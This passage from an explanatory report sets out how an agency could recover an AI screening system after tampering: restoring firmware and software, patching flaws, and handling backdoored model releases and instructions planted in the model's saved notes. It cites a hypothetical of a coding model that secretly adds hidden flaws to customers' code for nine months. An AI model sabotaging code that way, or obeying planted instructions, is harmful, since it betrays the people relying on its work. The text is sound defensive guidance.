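- installers for the operating system, inference server and every other package, in the exact versions used
- firmware for the server boards, management controllers, accelerators and network cards
- the publishers' public keys, the expected hashes and the expected start-up values
- several generations of the document store and the agency's own settings

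Older backups matter because operators may not know when the tampering began. If the attacker got in three months ago, last month's backup may contain the attacker's changes.

The agency should restore the firmware first, because reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove altered firmware. A compromised management controller might falsely report that it had installed new firmware, so an engineer may have to write to the firmware chip directly or replace the board. The agency should then reinstall the software, load the verified weights and change every password and key the old system held.

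Restoring an unaltered copy also restores any flaw that was already in it. If an intruder got in through the Triton flaws, they could do so again after a reinstall, because the agency's offline installer contains the same flaws. The agency would have to bring in a repaired version before reconnecting the server. If no repair existed, it could turn off the functions the attack needed. Reloading a model likewise restores any backdoor in the publisher's release, and restoring the document store could bring back an instruction an attacker had left in the model's saved notes.

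The agency also has to deal with the work the system did while compromised. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an extreme case in which an AI company finds out that its coding model has been adding hidden flaws to customers' programs for nine months. The customers can't tell which code is safe, so they have to rewrite years of software.

The agency's task would be easier if it had kept the original documents. At 300 documents a day, nine months of work comes to about 81,000. A rebuilt system that took ten seconds over each could reread them all in a little over nine days, and officers would need to examine only the consignments on which the old and new results differed. The agency should use a different developer's model for this, because if the backdoor was in the original release, a fresh copy of the same model would leave the same company off the list.
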